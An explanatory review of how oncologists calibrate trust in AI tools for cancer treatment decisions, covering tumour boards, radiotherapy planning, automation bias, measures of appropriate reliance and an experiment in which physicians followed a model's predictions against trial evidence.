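# Clinicians' Trust in AI for Cancer Treatment Planning: Calibration and the Risks of Deference

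## Cancer treatment decisions, AI advice and calibrated trust

Clinicians who treat cancer now use artificial intelligence (AI) software that predicts survival, suggests a radiation dose, outlines a tumour on a scan, drafts a treatment plan or answers questions about therapy. Its output is often good but sometimes wrong, so clinicians have to decide how much weight to give it for each patient. A clinician's trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's reliability in each situation. Researchers first studied this problem among pilots and industrial plant operators, and later in medicine. Calibration is difficult in cancer treatment because, for many patients, nobody can establish afterwards which treatment would have been best.

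### Choosing a treatment

The main cancer treatments are surgery, radiotherapy and drugs (chemotherapy, hormone treatment, immunotherapy and others), used alone or in combination. The strongest evidence for choosing between them comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. Professional bodies use the results to write guidelines for each type and stage of cancer.

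In many hospitals, a multidisciplinary meeting, or tumour board, then applies the guideline to the patient. Its core members are usually a surgeon, a medical oncologist (who prescribes the drugs), a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist, according to *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026). For a lung cancer, they may have to choose between surgery, tightly focused high-dose radiotherapy, drugs and a combination of these. One chest-cancer board described in the paper changed the existing plan in 40% of its lung cancer cases.

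*Patient Satisfaction and Supportive Care Pathways* describes the routine at a German head and neck cancer centre. The members review the examination findings, scans and tissue results, and reach consensus on a strategy that fits the guideline. They also consider the patient's other illnesses, wishes and performance status, a score for how well someone manages daily life. On the commonly used ECOG scale, 0 means fully active and 2 or more counts as poor.

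Boards often spend little time on that last part. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 studies of such meetings. In one study, participants heard about patients' other illnesses in only half of the cases and about non-medical matters in fewer than 10%. Sometimes the information does not exist yet. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* points out that fast-track diagnosis often brings a case to the meeting before anyone has told the patient that it is cancer.

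The patient's view therefore tends to enter later, in the consulting room. Schweiger and colleagues report that clinicians carry out between 64% and 96% of board recommendations. In the most recent studies, patient preference is the most common reason for not following them. A board's recommendation is a proposal, so departing from it is not necessarily a mistake.

### Where the evidence runs out

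Cancer trials exclude many of the patients oncologists treat. Iannantuono, Floudas and colleagues (2025), in *Performance status eligibility requirements and enrollment characteristics in cancer clinical trials*, examined 283 trials behind US approvals of drugs for solid tumours between 2009 and 2023. Of the 279 that set a performance status requirement, only 72 (25.8%) admitted patients with a poor score. The median share of participants scoring 2 was 4.3%, whereas between 18% and 34% of all lung cancer patients have poor performance status. Other criteria can exclude even more patients. *ICTIS* cites an analysis of 5,005 patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer, in which three criteria (another cancer, brain metastases and poor kidney function) would have excluded 48%. Oncologists still routinely offer drug treatment to older and frailer patients.

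Researchers can partly measure how well trial results apply to patients outside trials. Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, used records from about 280 US cancer clinics to imitate 11 landmark trials, after sorting patients into thirds by their predicted risk of death. One trial, KEYNOTE-189, tested adding the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy in advanced lung cancer, and median survival was 11.4 months longer with it. In the clinic records, the advantage was 4.0 months in the lowest-risk third, 1.4 in the middle and 0.4 in the highest. Some of the difference from the original trial may come from the method, since the imitated trials showed weaker effects than the originals even among patients who met the strict entry rules. The method less easily explains why the advantage shrank as predicted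 risk rose.

Even for patients who would have qualified for the trial, its average result does not identify who will respond. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) distinguishes risky choices, which have known odds, like a bet on a coin toss, from uncertain ones, which have no agreed odds. Treating a fit 60-year-old with a common tumour is closer to a risky choice, while treating a frail 82-year-old with failing kidneys is closer to an uncertain one. AI models have a similar limitation because developers build them from past patients' data. Their output is less dependable for under-represented patients, meaning those unlike most patients in the training data.

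### Radiotherapy, from scan to treatment

Much of the research on AI and cancer treatment concerns radiotherapy, which proceeds in a fixed order.

1. **Scan.** The patient lies in the treatment position for a planning CT scan.
2. **Contour.** Clinicians draw outlines, or contours, on the scan. They mark the visible tumour and then the clinical target volume (CTV), which adds the surrounding tissue likely to hold microscopic disease. They also outline each organ at risk, a healthy organ near the target whose dose they must limit.
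3. **Plan.** A planner uses software to set the directions, shapes and strengths of the beams, so that the target receives the prescribed dose and the organs stay within their limits.
4. **Fractions.** The machine delivers the dose in portions called fractions, often one each working day for several weeks, which gives healthy tissue time to repair itself. Some treatments use a few large fractions instead.

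*The impact of intravenous iodinated contrast agents on radiotherapy dose calculation* gives typical margins for lung cancer. The clinicians extended the visible tumour by 5–8 mm to make the CTV, then added another 5–15 mm for breathing, other movement and imperfect positioning. Their organs at risk were the spinal cord, lungs, heart and oesophagus. Clinicians can usually see an organ's edge on the scan, but they infer the edge of the CTV from tissue studies and from where tumours came back in earlier patients, because current imaging cannot show it (*Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning*).

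The dose itself is a compromise between two curves. Tumour control probability (TCP) is the estimated chance that a given dose controls the tumour. Normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) is the estimated chance that the same dose injures healthy tissue to some stated degree. Both rise with dose, and the useful doses lie in the gap between them. *Impact of variation in the α/β of cervical cancer* uses a standard formula to find the best point, the probability of control without complication at dose D:

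TCP(D) × (1 − NTCP(D))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dose gives a TCP of 0.70 and an NTCP of 0.10, so that TCP × (1 − NTCP) is 0.63. A higher dose raises the TCP to 0.80 but the NTCP to 0.25, and the product falls to 0.60. On this measure, the patient is slightly worse off despite better tumour control. But weighting an injury as heavily as a recurrence is a value judgement, and a patient who dreads recurrence far more than breathlessness could sensibly prefer the higher dose.

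The curves are also less certain than they look. Tumours differ between patients, and the dose that reaches them varies with the delivery, the calculation and the contours. Most clinical studies still fit TCP curves as if the delivered dose were free of error. According to *Translational tumor control probability modeling for NSCLC*, this can bias both the position and the steepness of the curve. Because the margin is so narrow, a small shift in either curve changes the best dose.

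### The kinds of AI tool

An *outcome predictor* estimates what will happen to a patient, but not which treatment would change that outcome. For example, Orcutt and colleagues sorted patients using a model that estimates risk of death from age, weight loss, performance status, tumour markers and blood tests. For one-year survival in advanced lung cancer, it scored 0.783 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, compared with 0.689 for a model based on an established prognostic index.

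A *dose recommender* goes further and suggests a treatment dose. It typically estimates tumour control and toxicity for one patient at several doses, then picks the dose that best balances the two. The National Cancer Institute's *Will Experts Use Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Making Cancer Treatment Decisions?* describes a study that tried this sort of AI advice with clinicians making lung and liver cancer treatment decisions. Issam El Naqa, the study's senior author, says the narrow window for treatment is a reason to want such help, but concedes that today's tools "aren't perfectly accurate".

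*Contouring software* draws the outlines in step 2 and is among the most mature uses of AI in radiotherapy. In *Potential normal tissue sparing in vulvar cancer using intensity modulated proton therapy*, for example, a commercial AI program helped outline healthy organs, while radiation oncologists drew the target volumes. NICE, England's health technology assessor, accepted such programs for use in the National Health Service in *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), provided that a professional always reviews the contours. Review is needed because the programs can fail on unusual anatomy or poor images, and they occasionally place an organ in the wrong part of the body.

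*Planning software* drafts step 3 from earlier plans. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) warns that such software often learns a hospital's own preferences rather than the best strategy for patients in general. If the planners at one centre have always protected the heart by accepting more radiation to the lungs, software trained on their plans will tend to do the same, and its drafts will look right to those planners.

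Language models, the technology behind chatbots, give written advice on written cases. *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model* compared an older OpenAI model's advice with the decisions tumour boards in Ankara had reached for 610 patients.

### Trust, reliance and two meanings of calibration

Research on automation distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. In medicine, trust is a clinician's belief that a tool or one of its recommendations is reliable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. They measure reliance by how closely the clinician's final decision follows the tool's output.

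Clinicians' reliance on AI depends on their trust in it, but also on workload, time and self-confidence. An oncologist may trust a planning program but ignore it because it takes too long to open, or doubt a suggested dose but accept it at the end of a crowded clinic. Deference is a narrower form of reliance in which the clinician adopts the recommendation in place of her own judgement. If she had already arrived at the same dose herself, she is agreeing with the tool rather than deferring to it.

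Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph, with a system's actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and the user's perception of it on the vertical. Overtrust lies above the line and undertrust below it. A user whose trust is right only on average can still appear well calibrated on this graph. Lee and See add two properties that trust needs if it is to be calibrated for each patient. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows changes in the system's capability. A clinician who is equally confident in a contouring program on a textbook chest and on one altered by surgery has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust is matched to the right part of the system or the right occasion, as when a clinician trusts the program's outlines of the lungs but not of the oesophagus.

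Calibration can also describe a model, in which case it means that the model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of lung inflammation and about 30 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated at that level. This is separate from whether a clinician's trust in the model is well calibrated. She may trust a well-calibrated model too much, for instance by reading a 30% risk as a firm prediction that her patient will be fine. She may also have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model, if she knows that it overstates toxicity and discounts its estimates accordingly. A model that assigned every patient the average risk would be well calibrated but too uninformative to help anyone choose a treatment.

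Clinicians can make two errors when relying on an AI tool. Overreliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right and their own decision is wrong. The older literature calls closely related errors misuse and disuse.

### Where the idea of automation bias came from

Both errors occurred in industry before medical AI existed. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed the first model centred on people's trust in automation, to help calibrate how much they relied on decision aids.

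The term *automation bias* comes from research on cockpits in the 1990s. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking and thinking carefully. The errors take two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiotherapy reviewer overlooks a diseased lymph node that the software left out of the contour. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking, or against other evidence, as when an oncologist accepts a suggested radiation dose despite contrary evidence from a scan.

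Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simulated flying task in which students made both kinds of error. They followed the aid on an average of 3.9 of the 6 occasions when it was contradicted by instruments they knew to be accurate. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the problem. Students who had the aid still performed better overall than those who did not, which shows that a tool can raise average performance while introducing errors of its own.

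### Why treatment differs from diagnosis

In Skitka's simulator, there was always a right response, and participants could find it by checking the gauges. Diagnosis is often similar. If a program marks a lung nodule as cancer, a biopsy can usually show whether it is, which gives researchers a reference answer (the decision or outline that a study counts as correct).

Clinicians cannot check a treatment decision the way they can check a diagnosis with a biopsy. Suppose an oncologist gives a moderate dose and the tumour returns. A higher dose might have controlled it, or might have scarred the lung and still failed. The oncologist can observe only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

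Trials get round this problem by comparing groups, but their results are averages. Researchers can also compare groups in hospital records. Orcutt and colleagues weighted their patients so that those on the new drug resembled those on the alternative in age, performance status, tumour markers and predicted risk. But weighting can balance only recorded characteristics. If doctors gave the new drug to patients who looked stronger in ways the records didn't capture, the drug will appear better than it is. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* cites this residual confounding as one reason to read a recent study of this type with caution.

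Some of these tools are easier to check than others. Researchers can test a survival predictor by following a group of patients who received the treatments it assumed, and a reviewer can compare an organ contour with the visible organ. For a clinical target volume (CTV), a dose or a choice between surgery and drugs, researchers need a substitute for the truth, such as an expert panel, a guideline or a tumour board's decision. The Ankara comparison used tumour board decisions, so a high score there would mean that the model agreed with the boards. If a board had overlooked a patient's kidney disease or never learned her wishes, a model that repeated the oversight would count as correct.

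Judgments of "overreliance" and "underreliance" are therefore only as reliable as the reference answer they are based on. If an oncologist replaces her own dose with the model's, she has clearly relied on it, but it may be impossible to determine whether she relied on it too much. Some tumours return even after the best possible treatment, so she can learn little from a recurrence about whether the advice was good. This means that the usual way of calibrating trust, by watching a tool succeed and fail, works poorly.

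## When following a model helps and when it harms

An oncologist who can learn little from a tool's past successes and failures has to judge its advice in other ways. Knowing how treatment models go wrong helps, because some errors leave signs that she could notice when she sees the patient. She also needs a rough idea of how many of her decisions following the model would improve and how many it would worsen, because routinely following it can help most of her patients and still harm a minority.

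### How treatment models come to err

Some developers train a model to reproduce clinicians' past prescriptions, much as planning software learns a hospital's preferences. The model may do this very well and still give poor advice, because it was trained to predict prescriptions, not patient outcomes. Clinicians at the hospital that supplied the prescriptions are unlikely to notice the poor advice, though a visiting colleague might.

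Training a model on patient outcomes is difficult. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) worked with the AI Clinician, a model for treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in intensive care. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, selects the combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs with the best estimated survival. Its developers had only the records of patients whom doctors had treated, so they had to estimate how patients would have done under the model's choices, which can introduce bias. The model's recommendations often differ from what bedside clinicians think best. A clinician looking at one surprising dose cannot tell whether it reflects this bias or a pattern that clinicians had missed.

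A more general problem is confounding, which adjustment for recorded characteristics cannot fully remove. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) measured how far it distorts registry comparisons by imitating 141 randomised trials with patients from a large US registry and comparing the effects on survival. Before any adjustment, the registry result fell within the trial's margin of error for 56% of trials. Adjusting for age, stage, other illnesses and similar factors raised that to 70%. For 57 of 92 trials that had found no significant difference between treatments, the adjusted registry analysis did find one. This was partly because the registry groups were typically about 16 times larger, so smaller differences became significant. But the registry also lacked performance status, which influences both the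 choice of treatment and survival. Kumar and colleagues found no feature of a trial that predicted whether the registry result would agree with it.

Better methods narrow the gap but do not close it. *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer* carefully imitates two trials of the drug using patient records. Like the trials, the analysis favoured the drug, but it gave a different estimate of the effect on overall survival. A clinician with a frail patient can find out whether a model built on such records includes frailty as an input. If it does not, she cannot tell how much the omission has shifted the model's estimate.

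Even an accurate outcome predictor can do harm if clinicians use it to choose treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a centre that wants to spare dying patients pointless radiotherapy. The centre treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients more likely to benefit.

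As a hypothetical example, suppose that the centre used to treat everyone, and that 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones survived six months. Under the new policy, the slow-growing group still has 60 survivors, but the fast-growing group, now untreated, has only 25. Fifteen more patients have died, yet anyone monitoring the model's accuracy would see an improvement, because its score for ranking patients by survival (where 0.5 is guessing) has risen from 0.60 to 0.68.

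Conversely, if a model picks out patients at high risk of recurrence and extra treatment then prevents many of the recurrences, its predictions will look worse. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it has changed nothing, and so was useless for the decision. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they show that the harm is possible but not how common it is. *From algorithms to action* (2022) says that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models does not guard against this harm. Clinicians gain some protection by asking which treatment a survival estimate assumes, because a poor forecast may mean that nothing works for such patients or that earlier doctors did not try to treat them.

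A clinician who knows which patients the developers trained a model on can see when her own patient is under-represented, for example because the patient is 82 or has a rare tumour. Missing evidence is harder to see in genetics, where a confidently worded report can rest on very little. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main databases of genetic variants have gaps for rare variants and for under-represented populations. Where sources conflict, a better language model may retrieve and summarise the conflict without resolving it. Some tools can abstain or offer several options for a patient unlike those in their training data, but many give the same sort of answer for everyone.

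A model may also have too few bad outcomes to learn from. If a treatment controls 95% of tumours, the records of 200 patients contain only 10 failures, and the model has to learn from those 10 which patients need a higher dose. A dose model for liver cancer had this problem. Clinicians can't detect the problem from the patient's case, so they depend on the developer to report the number of failures or a realistic range of uncertainty.

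The easiest problem to notice is that practice has changed since the training data ended. The patients in Kumar and colleagues' registry data were diagnosed between 2004 and 2014, before immunotherapy became standard for advanced lung cancer. A survival model built on such patients would now be out of date for many people with that disease, and an oncologist who knew the dates would understand why.

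Judging a model's advice case by case helps a clinician only when she can recognise some of the model's errors. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if the errors were purely random, she could not pick them out, and her best policy would be to follow either the model or her own judgement, whichever was right more often.

### Counting the decisions

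Suppose every patient has a reference answer, and the clinician and the model each reach an answer independently before the clinician sees the model's advice. The table gives invented numbers for 100 typical patients and 100 under-represented ones.

| Who is right | Typical patients | Under-represented patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 60 | 40 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 25 |
| Only the model | 20 | 10 |
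| Neither | 10 | 25 |

Let *a* be the share of good advice that she adopts, meaning advice that would correct a mistake of hers. Let *b* be the share of bad advice that she adopts, meaning advice that would replace her right answer with a wrong one. For typical patients, the number of correct final decisions is:

60 + 10(1 − b) + 20a

The clinician is right in the 60 cases where she and the model are both right. In the 10 where only she is right, she stays right if she resists the model, and in the 20 where only the model is right, she becomes right if she follows it. She is wrong in the remaining 10 whatever she does, assuming that two wrong answers never lead her to a right one. For under-represented patients, the same reasoning gives 40 + 25(1 − b) + 10a.

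| The clinician's habit | a | b | Correct, typical | Correct, under-represented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No reliance | 0 | 0 | 70 | 65 |
| Full deference | 1 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| Indiscriminate following | 0.8 | 0.8 | 78 | 53 |
| Selective reliance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 84 | 68 |

Full deference adds 10 correct decisions per 100 for typical patients but loses 15 per 100 for under-represented patients. The clinician may never learn of this loss from a hospital's overall figures. If one patient in ten is under-represented, full deference raises the overall rate of correct decisions from 69.5% to 77%, which makes the tool look successful.

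A clinician who follows the model indiscriminately always scores between her own unaided score and the model's, so she can't beat the better of the two. To do better than both, she has to adopt good advice more readily than bad. With typical patients, following helps as long as *b* is less than twice *a*, a condition that almost any habit meets. With under-represented patients, *b* must be below 40% of *a*, so a clinician who adopts 80% of the good advice has to reject more than two-thirds of the bad to break even.

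Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which a person sees the model's advice from the start and either accepts or overrides it. If the model is right 70% of the time and the person accepts 70% of its advice, between 40% and 100% of the final decisions could be correct, depending on which advice she accepts. If she accepts advice at random, 58% will be correct on average. How often clinicians follow a tool therefore reveals little about whether they use it well.

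### When a mistake costs more than a success gains

The tables count every correct decision equally, but a wrong change of treatment may hurt the patient far more than a right one would help. Suppose that clinician and model disagree and that exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the probability that it is the model, *G* the gain from changing a wrong decision to a right one, and *L* the loss from changing a right decision to a wrong one. On average, following the model gains *pG* and loses (1 − *p*)*L*, so she should follow it only if:

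p > L / (G + L)

When the stakes are equal, the threshold is one half. Suppose instead that the model suggests a higher dose close to the bowel, and that a needless injury would do three times as much harm as better tumour control would do good. Then *L* = 3*G*, and the threshold is three-quarters.

The number to compare with this threshold is *p*, the model's accuracy when only one party is right, not its overall accuracy. The model in the table is right for 80 of 100 typical patients. Only one party is right for 30 of the 100, and the model is right for 20 of those 30, so *p* is only 67%. That justifies following the model when the stakes are equal but not when *L* = 3*G*. Full deference would then bring 20 gains of size *G* and 10 losses of size 3*G*, a net loss of 10*G*, even though it raises the number of correct decisions from 70 to 80. Selective reliance still yields a net gain of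 10*G*. For under-represented patients, *p* is 29%, and even selective reliance does net harm because five losses of size 3*G* outweigh eight gains of size *G*. The clinician should ignore the model for these patients unless she can become even more selective about when to follow it.

Medicine has long used a rule of this form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic threshold model, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat when no further test is available. That probability is 1/(1 + B/H), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *G* and *H* with *L* gives L/(G + L). For cases where the doctor could still order a test, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives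 two other thresholds, which also depend on the test's reliability and risks.

Djulbegovic and colleagues objected that the original rule did not explicitly include the patient's values. They also adapted it to diagnosed patients at risk of recurrence. In their version, a patient should accept treatment if her risk of recurrence is above a threshold. That threshold is the risk of harm from treatment, multiplied by how heavily she weighs that harm against a recurrence, and divided by the proportion of recurrences that treatment prevents. Suppose a drug seriously harms 3% of patients and prevents 30% of recurrences (again invented numbers). For a patient who considers the harm and a recurrence equally bad, the threshold is 10%. If she considers the harm twice as bad, it is 20%. Two patients with identical scans and model output may therefore rightly receive different treatment, and a clinician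 who overrides the model for one of them has not necessarily relied on it too little.

People seem to take the stakes into account. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked members of the public to judge pictures of moles with a model's help. Participants preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer, and how readily they switched to the model's answer depended on their own first answer. A study that counts only right answers would classify some of those switches as overreliance, though they may have been reasonable for someone worried about melanoma.

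Checking advice also takes time. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) includes the effort of checking when calculating how much a model helps, and argues that predictable performance can be worth a slight loss of accuracy. For example, if a contouring program fails only near metal implants, a busy reviewer knows where to look.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance on advice. *Relative AI reliance*, which equals *a*, is how often people who were wrong at first adopted the advice when it was correct. *Relative self-reliance*, which equals 1 − *b*, is how often people who were right at first kept their decision when the advice was wrong. Both measures require people to record a decision before they see the advice, which many clinical tools do not ask for.

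Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 online participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. They took the higher figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but converting the figures to *a* and *b* gives 0.30 and 0.28. Participants therefore adopted good and bad advice almost equally often, and seemed discerning mainly because they rarely changed their answers. Their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

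Simpler measures can hide the difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the *switch fraction*, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. In the typical group, the selective clinician switches in 18 of the 30 cases where only one party is right. A colleague with *a* and *b* both at 0.6 also switches in 18, but makes 76 correct decisions instead of 84. Combined scores have a similar weakness. In one experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented, but participants did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without).

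Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following a model too often from following it on the wrong occasions. With typical patients, the clinician who follows indiscriminately makes 78 correct decisions out of a possible 90. She switches to the model's recommendation 24 times, but only 20 switches would improve her decisions. If she had chosen the best 24 occasions to switch, she would have made 86 correct decisions. She therefore loses 4 decisions by switching too often, which a general warning to trust the model less would address, and 8 by switching for the wrong patients, which it would not.

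To score 90, she would need some way of telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If nothing in the patient's record showed when the model was wrong, the ideal decision-maker would follow the model every time and score 80. By this standard, a clinician who follows wrong advice that nobody could have recognised as wrong was unlucky, but the usual case-by-case definition counts her as overrelying.

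Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 10 scored only whether participants followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice in their final decisions, while another 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The participants in 20 of the studies were lay people, often doing tasks outside their expertise, so the typical values of *a* and *b* in this literature may not apply to oncologists. Clinicians also do not always accept or reject advice as a whole. Many of the 24 intensive care clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study accepted one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another. The table has no obvious category for an oncologist who accepts a higher total dose but spreads it over more fractions.

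### Very strong models and shared mistakes

As a model becomes more accurate, the risk from underreliance grows relative to the risk from overreliance. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a model is right for 95. The clinician and the model are both right for 70 patients, only the clinician is right for 2, only the model is right for 25, and neither is right for 3. A clinician who catches both of the model's correctable errors but adopts just 60% of its good advice makes 87 correct decisions, while one who always follows the model makes 95. Overreliance can cause wrong decisions for at most 2 patients here, compared with 25 for underreliance. Full deference is well ahead even if *L* = 3*G*. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly find that to have any chance of outperforming a model that is 70% accurate, a person must accept more than 40% of its advice, rising to more than 80% for a model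 that is 90% accurate.

This argument for deference holds only where the model is that strong. A tool that is 95% accurate overall could still do badly with under-represented patients if they are a small enough share of the total. The clinician's most useful overrides would then mostly involve those patients.

Relying on the model more or less does not help patients for whom the clinician and the model are both wrong. Neither *a* nor *b* applies to these patients, and Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out all cases in which the clinician and the model agree. The older scoring method that Raees and Papangelis describe counts a shared mistake as overreliance, even though the clinician would have made it without the model.

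When a clinician and a model have learned from the same practice, they are wrong about the same patients more often than chance would predict. In the typical group, the clinician is wrong for 30 patients in 100 and the model for 20. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong for about 6 patients, but the table shows 10. In the under-represented group, it shows 25 rather than the 17 or so expected by chance. If they also make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, they are right for 60 of the 70 typical patients on whom they agree (86%), but for only 40 of the 65 under-represented ones (62%). The clinician is likely to read agreement as confirmation in both groups. In a department that has always underdosed older patients, a model trained on its prescriptions will agree with the oncologist's low dose, and a reviewer from the same department will probably approve it.

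## Experiments in which AI advice conflicts with other evidence

When a clinician and a model agree, they may share a mistake that goes unnoticed, so disagreement is more revealing. Researchers can create it by writing both the model's output and the evidence against it. Two teams have done this with physicians making treatment decisions. One team presented a model's predictions for a cancer patient that conflicted with the result of a randomised trial. The other had an AI sort patients incorrectly, then showed physicians recoveries that contradicted the AI's sorting.

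### A trial against a model

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) focuses on multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. New drugs for the disease appear quickly, and about 40% of patients in registry studies would not have qualified for the trials behind those drugs. According to an early conference report of the study, *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Multiple Myeloma Management* (Lam, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), the team emailed 284 physicians in early 2023, offering a $50 gift card, and 32 took part. Half were internal medicine residents. Most of the others were still training in blood diseases or cancer, and only three were attending specialists. All were under 40.

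Each physician treated 12 versions of one invented patient, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma. The versions differed in his performance status (ECOG 0 or 3), in whether he had kidney disease or chronic lung disease, and in whether the chromosomes of his cancer cells put him at high risk. The physician chose between two fictitious treatments, "treatment red" and "treatment blue", so nobody could draw on experience with a real drug. Physicians learned about the treatments only from charts of side effects and of how long patients lived without their disease getting worse.

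The evidence arrived in steps.

1. **Trial.** The simulated trial was the same for every patient. Red held the disease back for longer than blue, with similar side effects. A banner stated whether this patient would have met the trial's entry criteria.
2. **Predictions.** The physician then saw a model's forecasts for this patient under each treatment. The team showed forecasts instead of a recommendation because earlier research had found that explicit advice sways people more.
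3. **Facts about the model.** A short text stated whether the training data contained similar patients and how well the model had performed on patients from other institutions.

After each step, the physicians chose a treatment and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. From the second step on, they also rated the model's reliability. The table shows how many of the 32 chose red.

| Patient | Fits the trial | Similar patients in training data | Model: does red help survival? | Model: side effects | Red after trial | Red after predictions | Red after facts |
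|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Similar | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 30 | 23 | 24 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Similar | 32 | 11 | 10 |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | Worse with red | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | Similar | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| F | No | Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 25 | 15 | 14 |
| G | No | Yes | No | Similar | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| H | No | Yes | No | Worse with red | 26 | 3 | 1 |
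| I | No | No | Yes | Similar | 27 | 29 | 24 |
| J | No | No | Yes | Worse with blue | 21 | 28 | 22 |
| K | No | No | No | Similar | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| L | No | No | No | Worse with blue | 21 | 27 | 18 |

When the model predicted no survival benefit from red, most of the 32 physicians abandoned that treatment: 21 (66%) did so for patient C, 28 (88%) for D and 23 (72%) for K. For patient B, the model's predictions matched the expectation that red would work but included more side effects, and only nine physicians (28%) changed their choice.

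### Whether the switching was overreliance

Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a tendency towards automation bias, partly because physicians often sided with the model before reading anything about its training or validation. But the study required physicians to choose in the second step and gave them facts about the model only in the third. An oncologist in a clinic could ask about the model first or put off the decision. The second step does show that physicians were willing to trust a model without knowing how it had been trained or validated. One attending said in a later interview, "I take it at face value, assume it's a perfect model".

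For patients C and D, switching is easy to defend. Men with high-risk chromosomes might gain nothing from red even if the trial group as a whole does, and a model trained on many such men could detect this. For D, the model also predicted more side effects with red, so a physician who believed it had little reason to choose red. Switching is even easier to defend for G and H, who were too frail for the trial but resembled patients in the training data. Nearly all the physicians eventually chose blue for them, which looks like a sensible preference for the evidence that fitted the patient.

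A careful physician might still have hesitated over patient C because confounding could have distorted the model's comparison of the two treatments, even though the model scored 0.91 out of 1 at ranking patients by survival. The text for patient B partly addressed this concern by stating that similar patients had been equally likely to receive either treatment.

The physicians' choices for Patient K are harder to explain away. He was too frail for the trial, and his kidney disease meant that the model's training data contained nobody like him. Yet when physicians learned about this gap in the data, only three of the 32 changed their choice, and the number choosing red rose from two to three.

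K and G are men who differ only in K's kidney disease, and the model made the same kind of prediction for both. On the trial data alone, 25 physicians chose red for each of them, so kidney disease by itself seems not to have influenced the choice. After the third step, 27 chose blue for G and 29 for K. The physicians therefore followed the model at least as often for K, for whom it had no relevant training, as for G. Yet they rated its reliability lower for K, at 4.8 on average compared with 6.5 for G. Measuring trust alone would therefore have suggested that the disclosure worked.

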